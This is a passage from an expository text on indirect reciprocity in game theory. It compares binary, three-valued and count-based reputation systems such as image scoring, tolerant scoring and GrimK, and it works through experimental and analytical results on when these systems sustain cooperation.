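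An extra good act raises a recipient's chance of help by the same amount whether every donor becomes slightly more willing to help or a few donors switch from refusing to helping. A population with mixed thresholds doesn't support the binary model either, because two reputation values would be enough for these decisions only if all donors used the same threshold.

The difference matters for models in which each donor responds by degrees, but the experimental evidence on this point is weak. Engelmann and Fischbacher looked for people who always helped above some cutoff and never below it, and who also helped whenever the recipient's record was hidden. They found one among 80, although some of the four people who helped everyone may have had a cutoff but never met a recipient whose record fell below it. They classed 39 participants as reciprocal, meaning that their help clearly rose with the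 recipient's score.

Clean thresholds may be more common than this suggests, because the test was strict and the data were sparse. Each participant made only about 20 decisions with a visible record, spread over six scores, and the lowest score hardly ever came up. A participant's threshold may also have changed between decisions. In the game of Bolton and colleagues, donors gave 71.0% of the time if they had received a gift in their last turn as recipient and 32.9% if they had not. Someone who is lenient after a gift and strict after a refusal will seem to respond by degrees, even if she applies a sharp cutoff each time. Swakman and colleagues had about 50 decisions per person, but they used the curves fitted to each person to test whether help rose with the record, not how abruptly it rose.

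Uncertainty can also make helping rise gradually with a recipient's record. Suppose a donor believes that people are either decent or selfish. If a recipient has helped three times out of five, she can't tell which kind he is, and she may help such people about half the time. Her response is graded because she is more confident about some recipients than others, even though she sorts people into only two categories. Bolton and colleagues suspect that a partial record works in roughly this way, as a noisy signal of how cooperative someone is. Donors' habit of looking up more information about people with mixed records also fits this account, since they would have less reason to do so if they regarded "mixed" as a settled grade.

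The way researchers display a reputation also limits what they can find. Seeing a score such as "3 out of 5" encourages donors to respond by degrees, which they cannot do if they see only one act or the word "bad". The rating scales in the Japanese experiments had a midpoint, which made a neutral answer easy to give. In all the games, donors had to give the whole gift or nothing, so the results can show that people with better records get help more often, but not that any donor would give them a bigger gift.

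### A refusal that costs almost nothing

In the last two rows of the Zurich table, a player with four good acts out of five received help almost as often as one with a perfect record, and saved the cost of the fifth. Players with a score of 4 earned the most in all five sessions. Participants seem to have noticed this, because while their record was visible, they helped more when their score was below 4 and less when it was above, and 4 was the most common score. When their record was hidden, the most common score was 0.

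Engelmann and Fischbacher found that 43 of the 80 participants at least doubled their rate of helping when others could see their record, and 20 of these never helped when their record was hidden. Participants in the group of 43 who ignored the recipient's record earned 1.23 times their session's average. Participants who considered the recipient's record, and changed their own behavior little or not at all when their own record was visible, earned 0.69 times the average. Some participants therefore did help in order to build up a score they could benefit from later, and doing so was profitable. Leimar and Hammerstein had argued in 2001, against Nowak and Sigmund's explanation of cooperation, that players who help only to keep up their own score can take over a population of players who consider only the recipient's score. Engelmann and Fischbacher see their results as support for this objection.

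Players would face the same temptation under the norm that Yamamoto and colleagues identified in 2025. They tested whether the norm could sustain cooperation in a simulated population with b = 3 and c = 1, in which players differed in whether they helped good, neutral and bad recipients. When 2% of attempts to help failed and random newcomers entered at a rate of 2%, players who helped good and neutral recipients took over, and nearly every encounter ended in help. When 5% of attempts failed and newcomers entered at a rate of 1%, the population got stuck with players who helped only neutral recipients, and cooperation stayed at about a third.

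None of these players looked at their own reputation before acting. Suppose Ana does, in a population that helps everyone who is good or neutral. When she is good, she refuses to help a deserving recipient and falls to neutral. She then helps the next person and becomes good again. She receives as much help as everyone else but gives it half as often, so her average net payoff from one turn as donor and one as recipient is 2.5, compared with 2 for the others. The simulation shows that a norm like the one people described can keep out indiscriminate defectors, but it does not test the norm against the kind of player who did best in Zurich.

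### Ratings outside the laboratory

*Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment* (van Apeldoorn and Schram, 2016) reports an experiment in an online community of 5.5 million members who give one another a free service when they travel. The researchers created profiles that differed only in their history. Some had references from people they had served, while others had references from friends who called them good people. They sent 189 requests from these profiles to members around the world. Members accepted 28.1% of requests from profiles with a history of service and 12.9% of requests from the other profiles.

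So strangers outside the laboratory also reward a record of helping, and they distinguish it from a merely pleasant character. In three-valued models, this is the difference between good and neutral. A binary model has to count newcomers as either good or bad, and if it counts them as good, it can't represent this difference. But the experiment had no profile with a record of refusing people, so it can't show whether members treat newcomers better than known refusers, which a true middle grade would require.

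Commercial rating systems are harder to interpret. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) describe them as attempts to imitate word of mouth, and on eBay buyers and sellers rate each other after a trade. But a buyer may avoid a badly rated seller only to protect her money, not because she cares how the seller treated others. Van Apeldoorn and Schram limited this motive as far as they could. They asked for help as guests of the service, using profiles that had no references about past behavior as guests.

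These systems also show that a record can be more fine-grained than the ratings that make it up. An eBay buyer can rate a trade as positive, neutral or negative, which is as coarse as the labels in the Japanese stories, but hundreds of these ratings add up to a fine-grained total. Two-valued ratings could do the same. When each observer privately regards everyone as either good or bad, many observers see some people as good, many see others as bad, and opinion is divided on the rest, according to *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*. An average of 80% positive may therefore measure how far the raters agree, and does not prove that any of them thinks in grades.

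People can also end up using only part of a long scale. In Zurich, 88% of visible scores were 3 or higher, so players mostly saw only three of the six possible values. Strategic players have good reason to keep their scores in the range that brings help, and when low scores are rare, people learn less about how others would treat players who have them.

People can also handle only a limited number of grades. Lee and colleagues argue that good and bad are often too crude for reporting an assessment, but that tracking everyone's reputation as an exact number would be too mentally demanding. Swakman and colleagues showed donors only three acts, with context for one of them, because they worried that donors would struggle to combine more. Donors who see the record on a screen do not have to remember it, but they still have to weigh it. In daily life people have to do both, so they more plausibly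 keep track of reputations as a few coarse grades than as a single bit or the eleven scores of the first simulations.

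## Does a third reputation rescue image scoring?

If people keep track of one another in a few coarse grades, the smallest change to a binary model is to add one grade between good and bad. Image scoring was a main reason Tanabe and colleagues worked out the effects of this change. Experimenters had reported that people reward those who help and withhold help from those who refuse, paying little attention to whom they refused, but in theory image scoring fails once people make mistakes.

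The known exceptions each needed a special assumption, such as everyone cooperating in the first round or defectors sometimes helping. Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) add another in *A model of local and global reciprocity*. Their model keeps two reputation values but divides the population into small neighborhoods. Players respond to a neighbor's latest act within the neighborhood and use public reputation only with strangers. Under image scoring, such players can resist invasion by both unconditional helpers and defectors, provided that neighborhoods are small and interactions with neighbors and strangers are suitably balanced. Tanabe and colleagues instead add a third reputation value and leave who meets whom unchanged.

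### One step up, one step down

In their model everyone is good, neutral or bad, and everyone knows everyone else's reputation. A donor helps or refuses depending on the recipient's reputation, so there are 2³ = 8 action rules. Besides always helping and never helping, the two most important are the generous discriminator, who helps good and neutral recipients, and the rigorous discriminator, who helps only good ones. An observer then approves or disapproves of the donor, depending on the act and the recipient's reputation. Two acts and three reputations make six cases, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign approval and disapproval.

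Execution errors and assessment errors each occur 2% of the time. For each of the 512 combinations, Tanabe and colleagues checked whether players with any other action rule could invade. They did the same for populations that mix two action rules.

Under what they call gradual updating, each verdict moves the donor one step up or down, unless she is already at that end of the scale. Let Φ be the chance that a donor wins approval. Once the population has settled, as many people fall from good to neutral as rise from neutral to good, and the traffic between neutral and bad balances too:

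p_G(1 − Φ) = p_N Φ

p_N(1 − Φ) = p_B Φ

Each grade is therefore (1 − Φ)/Φ times as common as the grade above it, which puts the three shares in the proportion Φ² : Φ(1 − Φ) : (1 − Φ)². These terms add up to 1 − Φ + Φ², so

p_G = Φ² / (1 − Φ + Φ²)

p_N = Φ(1 − Φ) / (1 − Φ + Φ²)

p_B = (1 − Φ)² / (1 − Φ + Φ²)

If reputations sometimes stay put after a verdict, the traffic slows equally in both directions and the shares don't change.

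If Φ = 0.96, 4% of donors are bad on a two-valued scale, because observers disapproved of their last action. On a three-valued scale, 95.8% are good, 4.0% are neutral and only 0.17% are bad, because a good donor becomes bad only after two disapprovals with no approval in between. The third value doesn't help defectors. They win approval only when an observer makes a mistake, so their Φ is 0.02 and they are bad 98% of the time on either scale.

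### Why a discriminator falls only to neutral

Suppose everyone is a generous discriminator and observers use image scoring. Ana, who is good, meets Bo, who is bad, and refuses to help him. The observer disapproves, as in the binary model, but Ana drops only to neutral, so donors still help her. The next time she is a donor, she almost certainly meets someone good or neutral, helps them, and becomes good again.

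Adding a neutral reputation stops the spread of bad reputations that ruins image scoring with two values. A bad person causes about one discriminator to drop to neutral before his next turn as a donor, but this leads to no further drops because nobody refuses a neutral discriminator. With both error rates at 2%, discriminators help in 97.8% of encounters, compared with about a third when there are only two values.

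High cooperation doesn't make image scoring stable, because a donor still has the same incentive toward every recipient. The third reputation does change how the penalty for refusing grows. With two values, each additional refusal lowers the donor's chance of getting help by the same amount, so a donor does best either by refusing whenever possible or by never refusing. With three, an occasional refusal barely lowers that chance, but further refusals lower it more as they become frequent enough to occur two in a row. The best rate of refusal is therefore somewhere between these extremes, and for some payoffs a generous discriminator comes closer to it than a donor with any other action rule.

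The equations of Tanabe and colleagues give these results for a rare newcomer among generous discriminators when b = 10 and c = 1. The last column is the average payoff from one turn in each role.

| Newcomer's action rule | Helps others | Receives help | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses bad recipients (same as the rest) | 97.8% | 97.8% | 8.8047 |
| Helps everyone | 98.0% | 97.8% | 8.8044 |
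| Refuses neutral recipients only | 94.0% | 97.4% | 8.7965 |
| Never helps | 0% | 2.0% | 0.1999 |

The generous discriminator does best, but someone who helps everyone loses only 0.0003 out of 8.8. This loss matters in the model's infinite population but would have little effect in a real one, where chance makes far larger differences. The protection against defectors, by contrast, is very large.

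### Different mixtures for different payoffs

The two near misses in the table show why the stable population depends on b/c. Someone who refuses neutral recipients gives 3.8% fewer gifts and receives 0.46% fewer. This lowers her payoff at b = 10 but raises it when b/c is below 8.23. Someone who helps even bad recipients gives 0.17% more and receives 0.0136% more, which raises her payoff when b/c is above 12.53. Tanabe and colleagues found three stable populations under image scoring.

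| b/c | Who makes up the stable population |
|---|---|
| 1.94 to 8.23 | Generous discriminators and players who refuse only neutral recipients |
| 8.23 to 12.53 | Generous discriminators alone |
| Above 12.53 | Generous discriminators and unconditional helpers |

In all three, more than 94% of encounters end in help.

The second type of player in the first row looks perverse, since she helps bad people and refuses to help neutral ones. Tanabe and colleagues treat her as a variant of the rigorous discriminator. Hardly anyone is bad, so the two behave almost identically, though she earns slightly more.

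The share of generous discriminators in the population, q, is easy to work out when errors are very rare. Suppose a good donor meets a neutral recipient. If she helps, she loses c, stays good and receives b on her next turn as a recipient, for a total of b − c. If she refuses, she becomes neutral, and only generous discriminators will help her before she can recover, so she expects qb. The two types coexist when qb = b − c, so q = 1 − c/b. In the running example, with b = 5 and c = 1, 80% of players are generous. With errors at 2%, the share is about 90%.

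The same reasoning explains why b has to be about twice c. Players who refuse only neutral people make up a share c/b of the population, so a bad player still gets help from them. A defector therefore receives (c/b) × b = c, while everyone else receives b − c after paying for the help they give. The defector does worse only if b is larger than 2c.

Making errors rarer does not favor a population of generous discriminators alone. When Tanabe and colleagues lowered both error rates to 0.25%, such a population was stable only for b/c above 66.5, while a mixture of generous discriminators and players who refuse neutral recipients was stable from 1.99 to 66.5. This is because a refusal harms the player who refuses mainly when an error follows it. If errors almost never happen, players lose almost nothing by refusing a neutral recipient, so some will do it.

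These results concern stability against small disturbances. Tanabe and colleagues point out that a cooperative population can be stable in this sense but hard to reach from most starting points. They did not examine mixtures of more than two action rules, and everyone in their model judges by the same norm.

### What happens to standing, judging and shunning

Image scoring is one of 64 assessment rules, and the results for the others show how much of the binary theory carries over. Of the 512 combinations, 108 are stable for some value of b/c. Nobody ever helps in 64 of these, and the other 44 form 22 pairs that differ only in that good and bad are swapped. Twelve of the 22 pairs achieve substantial cooperation, which Tanabe and colleagues define as help in more than half of encounters for some b/c below 20.

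Under all twelve rules, observers approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one. The rules differ in how observers judge acts toward neutral and bad recipients. In the table, "standing" means they approve of both helping and refusing, "judging" means they approve only of refusing, "shunning" means they approve of neither, and "scoring" means they approve only of helping.

| Toward neutral recipients | Toward bad recipients | Whom donors help | Cooperation | b/c must exceed |
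|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or judging | Standing or judging | Good only | 94.1% | 1.004 |
| Standing or judging | Shunning | Good only | 93.9% | 1.004 |
| Shunning | Standing or judging | Good only | 65.7% | 1.018 |
| Scoring | Standing or judging | Good and neutral | 97.8% | 8.480 |
| Scoring | Shunning | Good and neutral | 97.8% | 8.108 |
| Scoring | Scoring | Good and neutral | 97.8% | 8.230 |

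Image scoring, in the last row, also has the upper limit of 12.53. In the last three rows, mixtures take over at lower values of b/c.

In the first row, donors treat neutral and bad people alike, so the norm works much like simple standing or stern judging with two values. The only difference is that someone with a bad reputation now needs two approvals to become good again, which has little effect. With the same error rates, simple standing with two values yields help in 94.2% of encounters. A middle grade adds little because justified defection already protects discriminators who refuse the right people.

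Shunning gains far more from the third value. Under the binary version, at most half the population stays good, and only about a third does when each kind of error occurs 2% of the time. In the third row of the table, where shunning applies only toward neutral recipients, 67% of people are good, 24% neutral and 9% bad according to the equations. Tanabe and colleagues found that cooperation under this norm approaches 100% as the error rate approaches zero.

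Their explanation is that donors can now win approval by refusing bad people. A neutral person still harms the reputation of the next donor she meets, about as much as a bad person does under binary shunning. But some of those donors are neutral themselves and become bad, after which they harm nobody's reputation, because observers approve of refusing them. Each round of contagion is therefore slightly smaller than the one before. Once most people are good, approval becomes more common than disapproval, and the share of good people keeps growing.

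The recovery is slow, though. With only one error of each kind per thousand acts, the same equations give help in 87% of encounters, whereas generous discriminators under image scoring would exceed 99%. The norm is also odd, since observers disapprove of refusing help to a neutral recipient but approve of refusing it to a bad one. Shunning toward both neutral and bad recipients is not among the twelve, so the extra label repairs shunning only when combined with justified defection against the bad.

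### The player who watches only herself

None of the eight action rules lets a donor consider her own reputation. Leimar and Hammerstein warned in 2001 about donors who act on their own reputation, a strategy later theorists call Self. In the three-valued model, a Self player refuses when she is good and helps when she is neutral or bad, regardless of the recipient. The most successful students in the Zurich experiment did something similar.

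In a population of generous discriminators, with no errors, a Self player alternates between good and neutral, as Ana did when she exploited the norm from the Japanese stories, and donors help her every time. With b = 5 and c = 1, she nets an average of 5 − ½ = 4.5 from a turn in each role, while the others net 4. Self still earns more when there are errors. In the example with b = 10, it earns 9.10, compared with 8.80 for everyone else. The neutral grade lets donors keep helping Ana after she refuses Bo, but it also lets them keep helping a Self player no matter whom she refuses, because observers who judge only the act cannot tell the two refusals apart.

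Tanabe and colleagues found that Self invades every stable population in the last three rows of the table, including the mixtures. Players who refuse to help neutral people reduce Self's gains, but in the stable mixture for b = 5 and an error rate of 2%, a Self player still earns about 4.1, compared with about 3.9 for the residents.

The populations in the first three rows resist the Self player. Rigorous discriminators help only good people, so a Self player who alternates between good and neutral gets help half the time. In the running example, she nets 2.5 − 0.5 = 2, half of what the others earn. Players can exploit a middle reputation only if it still brings help, and it protects honest discriminators under image scoring on the same condition.

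This considerably qualifies the claim that a third reputation rescues image scoring. Tanabe and colleagues did not include Self among the invaders in their first version, a technical report issued in May 2012, and in its abstract they reported cooperation under image scoring "without special conditions". They changed this to "under some mild conditions" in the later version.

### Letting a good name drop all the way

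The result depends mainly on how fast a reputation can fall. In the second kind of updating, which Tanabe and colleagues call saltatory, a good donor whose action is disapproved of drops straight to bad with some probability and to neutral otherwise. They set this probability at one half and kept upward changes gradual. With a 2% error rate, Self could no longer invade any of the cooperative populations.

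The calculation is short if we again leave out errors and assume that everyone else is a generous discriminator. Each time a Self player refuses, she saves c. With probability β she lands at bad and stays there until her next turn as a donor, which on average costs her one gift worth b. Refusing therefore pays only if c is larger than βb, and the discriminators are safe if

β > c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, Self players earn less than the others only if more than one in five of their refusals while good drops them to bad. At β = ½, a Self player is good 40% of the time, neutral 40% and bad 20%. She receives help 80% of the time and gives it 60% of the time, for a net payoff of 3.4, compared with 4 for the others. Discriminators rarely risk dropping to bad, because they keep helping when they are good and can drop only after a mistake or after refusing one of the few bad players.

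The protection has a drawback, since observers also drop the unlucky all the way to bad. Under image scoring, the share of bad people rises from 0.17% to 4.7% and cooperation falls from 97.8% to 93.4%. That share is slightly above the 4% that Φ = 0.96 would give with only two values, so much of the cushioning from the neutral reputation is lost. Enough remains to stop bad reputations from spreading, because half of those who refuse a bad person still fall only to neutral. The protection is also incomplete. Tanabe and colleagues found that, over a wider range of error rates and payoffs, the discriminators resist Self only on one side of a boundary.

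Self still invaded when reputations could jump in the other direction. When a single approved act could make a bad person good again half the time, cooperation under image scoring stayed at 97.8%. Self players don't need this faster recovery because their reputations hardly ever fall to bad.

In the extreme case, a good player who refuses to help always drops straight to bad and needs two steps to become good again. This resembles a scheme that the economist Michihiro Kandori proposed in 1992, in which a guilty player has to help innocent players several times in succession to become innocent again. For image scoring with three values, then, the best defense against Self is to lower reputations sharply when players refuse to help, while how readily reputations recover matters much less.

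### Tolerant scoring

Ulrich Berger had reached a similar result by a different method in *Learning to cooperate via indirect reciprocity* (2011), where he proposed tolerant scoring, a first-order rule that overlooks single defections. A donor learns of two of the recipient's past acts and refuses to help only if both were refusals. Donors keep no running reputation for anyone, but two, one or no good acts in the pair correspond to good, neutral and bad reputations.

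In slides for a talk, Berger (2010) modeled tolerant discriminators competing with unconditional helpers and defectors, with players gradually switching to whichever strategy currently has the highest payoff. For suitable payoffs, everyone ends up a discriminator and mostly cooperates. But he left out stricter discriminators, who refuse to help after a single bad act. As Berger and Grüne (2014) object in *Evolutionary Stability of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring*, the outcome depends heavily on which strategies a model includes.

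Berger and Grüne (2016), in *On the stability of cooperation under indirect reciprocity with first-order information*, admit every threshold. Donors see a random sample of n past acts and tolerate up to some number of refusals. Attempts to help fail with probability α, and observers make no mistakes. If someone has helped in a share p of her past acts, a donor who sees one act helps her with probability (1 − α)p. This is always less than p, so cooperation dwindles to nothing. A donor who sees two acts and forgives one helps with probability

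(1 − α)(1 − (1 − p)²).

In a population of such donors, p settles where this expression equals p, at 2 − 1/(1 − α), which is 98.0% when α is 2%. The squared term is the chance of drawing two refusals, and it plays the same role as the (1 − Φ)² in the share of bad people. Berger and Grüne attribute stability to the curvature this term creates. Stricter deviants lose a lot of help, and more tolerant ones gain too little to make up for what they give. Berger and Grüne prove that for any sample of n acts, with n at least two, a discriminating threshold is stable against all the others for some range of cost-benefit ratios, as long as α is below (n − 1)/n.

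For n = 2 and α = 2%, Berger and Grüne's formulas make the tolerant discriminator stable on its own when b/c is between about 12.8 and 25.3. Below this range, a mixture of tolerant and strict discriminators is stable. Tanabe and colleagues found the same pattern with three labels, including the stricter players at lower b/c. The two models store reputations differently, but in both the failure of image scoring is specific to binary reputations. Berger and Grüne call the instability an "artefact" of binary scores.

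They also claim an advantage over rules that use justified defection. Earlier work by others had found that even a tiny cost of building or passing on reputations ruins cooperation under those rules, whereas a population of threshold players survives small costs of observation because deviants earn strictly less. But a deviant can lose so little under image scoring with three labels that these costs may have to be very small.

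Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues (2024), in *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes*, partly answer the question of starting points. They call the tolerant rule "look twice, forgive once" and simulate how players imitate those who earn more. With b/c = 5 and both error rates at 2%, a wide range of starting mixtures of tolerant discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors ended up as populations of tolerant discriminators. When strict discriminators were included, the outcome was sometimes a tolerant majority with a small strict minority. A third label or a second observation can therefore help cooperation spread as well as protect it once established, although under most of these rules a few discriminators still can't take over a population of defectors.

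How well Self does depends heavily on how donors choose the two acts. Tanabe and colleagues describe tolerant scoring as a check on the last two rounds, so a player who alternates between helping and refusing always has one good act among the two and always gets help. If donors instead draw two acts at random from her whole past, as Berger and Grüne assume, they find two refusals a quarter of the time. In the running example without errors, she then nets 3.75 − 0.5 = 3.25, less than the 4 that the others earn, because her overall rate of helping now matters and the timing of her refusals does not. Berger and Grüne concede that someone who ignores other people's records and helps at random at the right rate would earn as much as their discriminators.

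## Can a count of past defections sustain cooperation?

Berger and Grüne's concession means that discriminators have no firm reason to discriminate. In *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) looked for conditions that would give them one. They doubt that most groups could find out whether each past refusal was justified, so in their model a record depends only on its owner's acts. But they also require a strict equilibrium, in which the prescribed act is the single best choice in every situation.

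### A record that only gets worse

In this model, both partners choose at the same time whether to cooperate. The payoffs are scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player and mutual defection 0.

| Player's own act | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −l |
| Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the gain from defecting on a partner who cooperates, and l is the loss from cooperating with a partner who defects. If g is smaller than l, a player loses less by cooperating when the partner cooperates too, which economists call strategic complementarity. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals mobbing a predator, which is always risky but much less so when others join in.

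Every player starts with a record of 0. Each defection adds 1, whoever the partner was. Cooperation leaves the record unchanged, but with probability ε it is mistakenly counted as a defection. Players survive each round with probability γ, and newcomers replace those who die.

Under the GrimK strategy, two players cooperate if both their records are below a cutoff K, and otherwise both defect. Records never improve, so a player who reaches K has a bad record for life. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) report in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*, an earlier version of the paper, that letting cooperation improve a record would not raise the maximum level of cooperation.

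When lives are long and errors rare, GrimK can sustain cooperation in a strict equilibrium only if

g < l/(1 + l),

and the share of players with good records can then approach l/(1 + l) but not exceed it. With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, l/(1 + l) is 2.5/3.5, or about 0.714. This is larger than 0.5, so cooperation is possible, with at most about 71% of players in good standing. Since both partners need a good record, they cooperate in only about 51% of encounters. Clark and colleagues prove that, in this limit, no other strategy with a permanent bad class can do better.

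### Why K can be neither small nor large

Let μ be the share of players with good records. Suppose Ana has a record of K − 1, so one more defection will make her record bad, and she meets Bo, whose record is already bad. Under GrimK, she should defect. If she cooperates instead, she loses l but keeps her good record. In each later round, she meets a good partner with probability μ, earns 1 and keeps her good record. Otherwise she meets a bad partner, defects and loses it. Ignoring errors and deaths, the value W of her good record satisfies W = μ(1 + W), so W = μ/(1 − μ). She will defect on Bo only if W < l, which is equivalent to μ < l/(1 + l).

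A newcomer, by contrast, is tempted to defect on a good partner, because with a record of 0 she can gain g and still have a good record. The defection hurts her only if she lives long enough to use up all her remaining steps. Her chance of doing so equals the share of the population with bad records, 1 − μ, so her average loss from defecting is (1 − μ) × μ/(1 − μ) = μ. She therefore cooperates only if μ is greater than g.

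The future payoff lost by defecting thus rises from μ at record 0 to μ/(1 − μ) at record K − 1, and all of these values must lie between g and l. If μ = 0.7, they run from 0.7 to 2.33, so they lie between 0.5 and 2.5.

The cutoff K determines μ. Clark and colleagues' *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* gives exact formulas for any lifespan and error rate. For g = 0.5, l = 2.5, an average lifespan of five rounds and an error rate of 2%, the formulas give these results.

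| K | Share with good records | Future cost of a defection at record 0 | Future cost at record K − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 64.7% | 0.61 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 99.96% | 0.02 | 3.62 |

Only K = 2 keeps both costs between 0.5 and 2.5. With K = 1, so many people have bad records that a good one is hardly worth protecting. With K = 3, almost nobody lives long enough to accumulate three defections, so newcomers lose almost nothing by defecting. But players with a record of 2 have so much to lose that they would cooperate even with bad partners.

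Longer lives require a higher cutoff. If players live for 100 rounds on average and errors occur 1% of the time, K = 37 can give a 71% share of players with good records. In 100 rounds, a player with a good record meets about 29 bad partners and defects on each of them, and all of those justified defections count against her. The record therefore needs many values, even though people treat one another in only two ways, so that players can make these defections without losing their good standing. Records of 0 and 36 bring the same treatment now, but merging them would break the system, because one more defection would bring only the second player to the cutoff.

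### How secure is the equilibrium?

Under the conditions in the table, a population that follows GrimK with K = 2 can settle with 64.7%, 92% or 99% of players in good standing. It settles at the workable share, 64.7%, if everyone starts with a bad record. If everyone starts with a clean record, it settles at 99%, where a newcomer gains 0.5 by cheating and loses only about 0.41 later.

For K = 37, the share can again be 58%, 71% or almost 100%. The 71% share satisfies the incentive conditions but is unstable. If slightly more people have good records, players meet fewer bad partners and defect less often, so records improve further. A small drop sends the share down to 58%. The formulas imply that, with long lives and rare errors, every share above 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, is unstable in this way. So 71% is a limit on what incentives allow, but a population would be unlikely to stay there.

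Frequent errors can help a population return to a higher share of players with good records after a disturbance. Clark and colleagues simulated a population with K = 5, an average life of ten rounds and an error rate of 10%, with g = 0.4 and l = 2.8. About 90% of players had good records. They then replaced 5% of the population with players who defected against anyone with even one recorded defection (K = 1). These players earned more at first, but their records soon became bad, and they died out.

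This shows that GrimK can withstand a stricter version of itself. It doesn't explain how cooperation starts, because defecting on everyone is also a strict equilibrium. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) found in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* that strict cooperation is impossible if players can erase their records.

### Why the donation game is excluded

In the donation game, giving costs c whatever the partner does, so if both partners can give, the scaled payoffs g and l both equal c/(b − c), or 0.25 in the running example. GrimK requires g < l/(1 + l), and the right-hand side equals c/b, or 0.2. This condition never holds, because c/(b − c) is always larger than c/b.

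No other strategy based on such records can do better, however many values the records can take. Suppose that, at her present record, Ana strictly prefers to help a good partner. Helping lowers her immediate payoff by c but protects her record, and the value of that protection depends only on her record and her action. Helping a bad partner has the same two effects, so she strictly prefers to help him too. She therefore helps either everyone or no one at any given record.

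The same is true of everybody else, so nobody's treatment depends on their record. A good record is worth nothing, and Ana has no reason to give up c for it. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, prove that always defecting is the only strict equilibrium under any record of this kind whenever g is at least l. This rules out cooperation in a strict equilibrium of the donation game, and also with the payoffs in Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton's 1981 article on cooperation, where g = 1 and l = 0.5.

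Image scoring with two reputation values failed because helping has the same effect on a donor's reputation whoever the partner is. With a longer record, that effect can change over time, but at any given moment it is still the same for every partner. Under strategic complementarity, the cost of cooperating depends on the partner, so a donor has a strict reason to cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones even if the effect on reputation does not differ between them.

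### Why image scoring with three values looked stable

This seems to contradict Tanabe and colleagues, who found stable cooperation under image scoring in the donation game once they added a neutral reputation, but their payoff equations show how both results can be right.

Consider a rare deviant in a population of generous discriminators, who help good and neutral recipients. She may respond to the recipient's reputation in any way she likes, but she ignores her own. Let x be the share of all her encounters in which she actually helps. Under image scoring, an observer approves of her when she helps and he sees it correctly, or when she refuses and he makes a mistake. With assessment errors of 2%, her chance of approval is

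Φ = 0.98x + 0.02(1 − x) = 0.02 + 0.96x.

It makes no difference whom she helped. Her chances of being good, neutral or bad depend only on Φ, and donors refuse her only when she is bad. With execution errors of 2%, she receives help with probability

0.98Φ/(1 − Φ + Φ²).

Her average payoff from one turn in each role is b times this probability, minus cx. Her own behavior affects this payoff only through x, her overall rate of helping.

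A generous discriminator helps in 97.8% of encounters. A donor who ignores reputations and refuses one recipient in 576 at random helps at exactly the same rate, so she earns the same payoff, 8.8047 if b = 10 and c = 1. Under the formula, the highest payoff is 8.8055, earned by someone who helps at random in 96.9% of encounters. A player who means to help everybody but fails 3.1% of the time, instead of the usual 2%, would therefore earn more than the discriminators.

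Tanabe and colleagues could not have found this deviant, because they compared only eight action rules, each of which prescribes either helping or refusing for each reputation. In a population of generous discriminators, these rules produce only eight rates of helping. Four are 93.8%, 94.0%, 97.8% and 98.0%, and the other four are below 5%. The best rate lies between 94.0% and 97.8%, but of the eight available rates, 97.8% earns the most. The stability they found therefore holds only among these eight rules.

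Their mixed populations can't resist random helpers either. In a mixture, two kinds of players help at different rates and earn the same payoff. Because each additional refusal does more harm than the one before, a random helper whose rate falls between those two earns more than either kind.

How much this matters depends on what strategies people can use. Berger and Grüne defend a restricted set, arguing that memory and reasoning are limited, and refusing one person in 576 at random is hardly a natural policy. But a deviant only has to be a little less reliable than other people, which takes no calculation, and nothing in the model selects against that. Her advantage is tiny, less than 0.001 out of 8.8. Still, a third value gives people no strict reason to refuse bad people in particular, and without such a reason, discrimination can slowly disappear.

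### Using the count for more than one cutoff

The condition for GrimK is demanding. If g stays at 0.25, l must be larger than one third, and even with l = 0.4 fewer than 29% of players can have good records. Clark and colleagues showed in 2021 that more elaborate strategies do much better. They kept records of a player's own acts but preserved the order of those acts. They also required that two partners never settle for an outcome when another, which they could sustain, would suit both better. Under these conditions, nearly everyone can cooperate, when lives are long and errors rare, if l is larger than g and one of two further conditions holds:

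- g is less than 1.
- l is greater than g + g².

With g = 0.25, any l above 0.25 is enough, so the donation game lies on the boundary. If neither condition holds, cooperation is impossible.

When g is less than 1, the strategy divides each person's history into several interleaved strands, and an act counts only within its own strand, as if behavior on Mondays affected only later Mondays. With more strands, an act takes longer to have consequences, and the player may die first. A community can therefore set the future loss from a defection between g and l by choosing the number of strands. GrimK instead needs a large group of people with bad records to keep that loss low enough.

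When g is 1 or more, cooperation requires a third kind of behavior, in which players with certain records cooperate with everyone, including partners who will defect on them. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. In their construction, new players defect on everyone. After a certain number of recorded defections, they start cooperating with partners who will cooperate in return. After more defections, they become supercooperators, and one further defection makes them defectors permanently.

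A worse record can make a player more generous, because a player on the last step before the permanently bad class has the most to lose and will incur l to stay there. Defectors can exploit these supercooperators, but supercooperators also collect defections more slowly, so fewer people end up in that class. Other players then meet fewer bad partners, and their records last longer too. Here the extra values affect how people act as well as how long they keep a good record.

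### Recording what the partner did

Strategic complementarity no longer matters if the record also includes what each partner did. Players can then count defecting on a cooperator as an offense and ignore defecting on a defector. In 2021, Clark and colleagues proved that such records can sustain nearly full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma, including the donation game when both partners can give. Players don't need to know the partner's earlier reputation, so they avoid the endless regress of checking whether each defection was justified by an earlier one.

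Letting players leave an encounter can have the same effect. If leaving is worth less than mutual cooperation, players are never tempted to leave a cooperative partner, so the community doesn't need to penalize doing so. Players can punish someone with a bad record by leaving, and a simple record of each player's own defections is enough to sustain cooperation.

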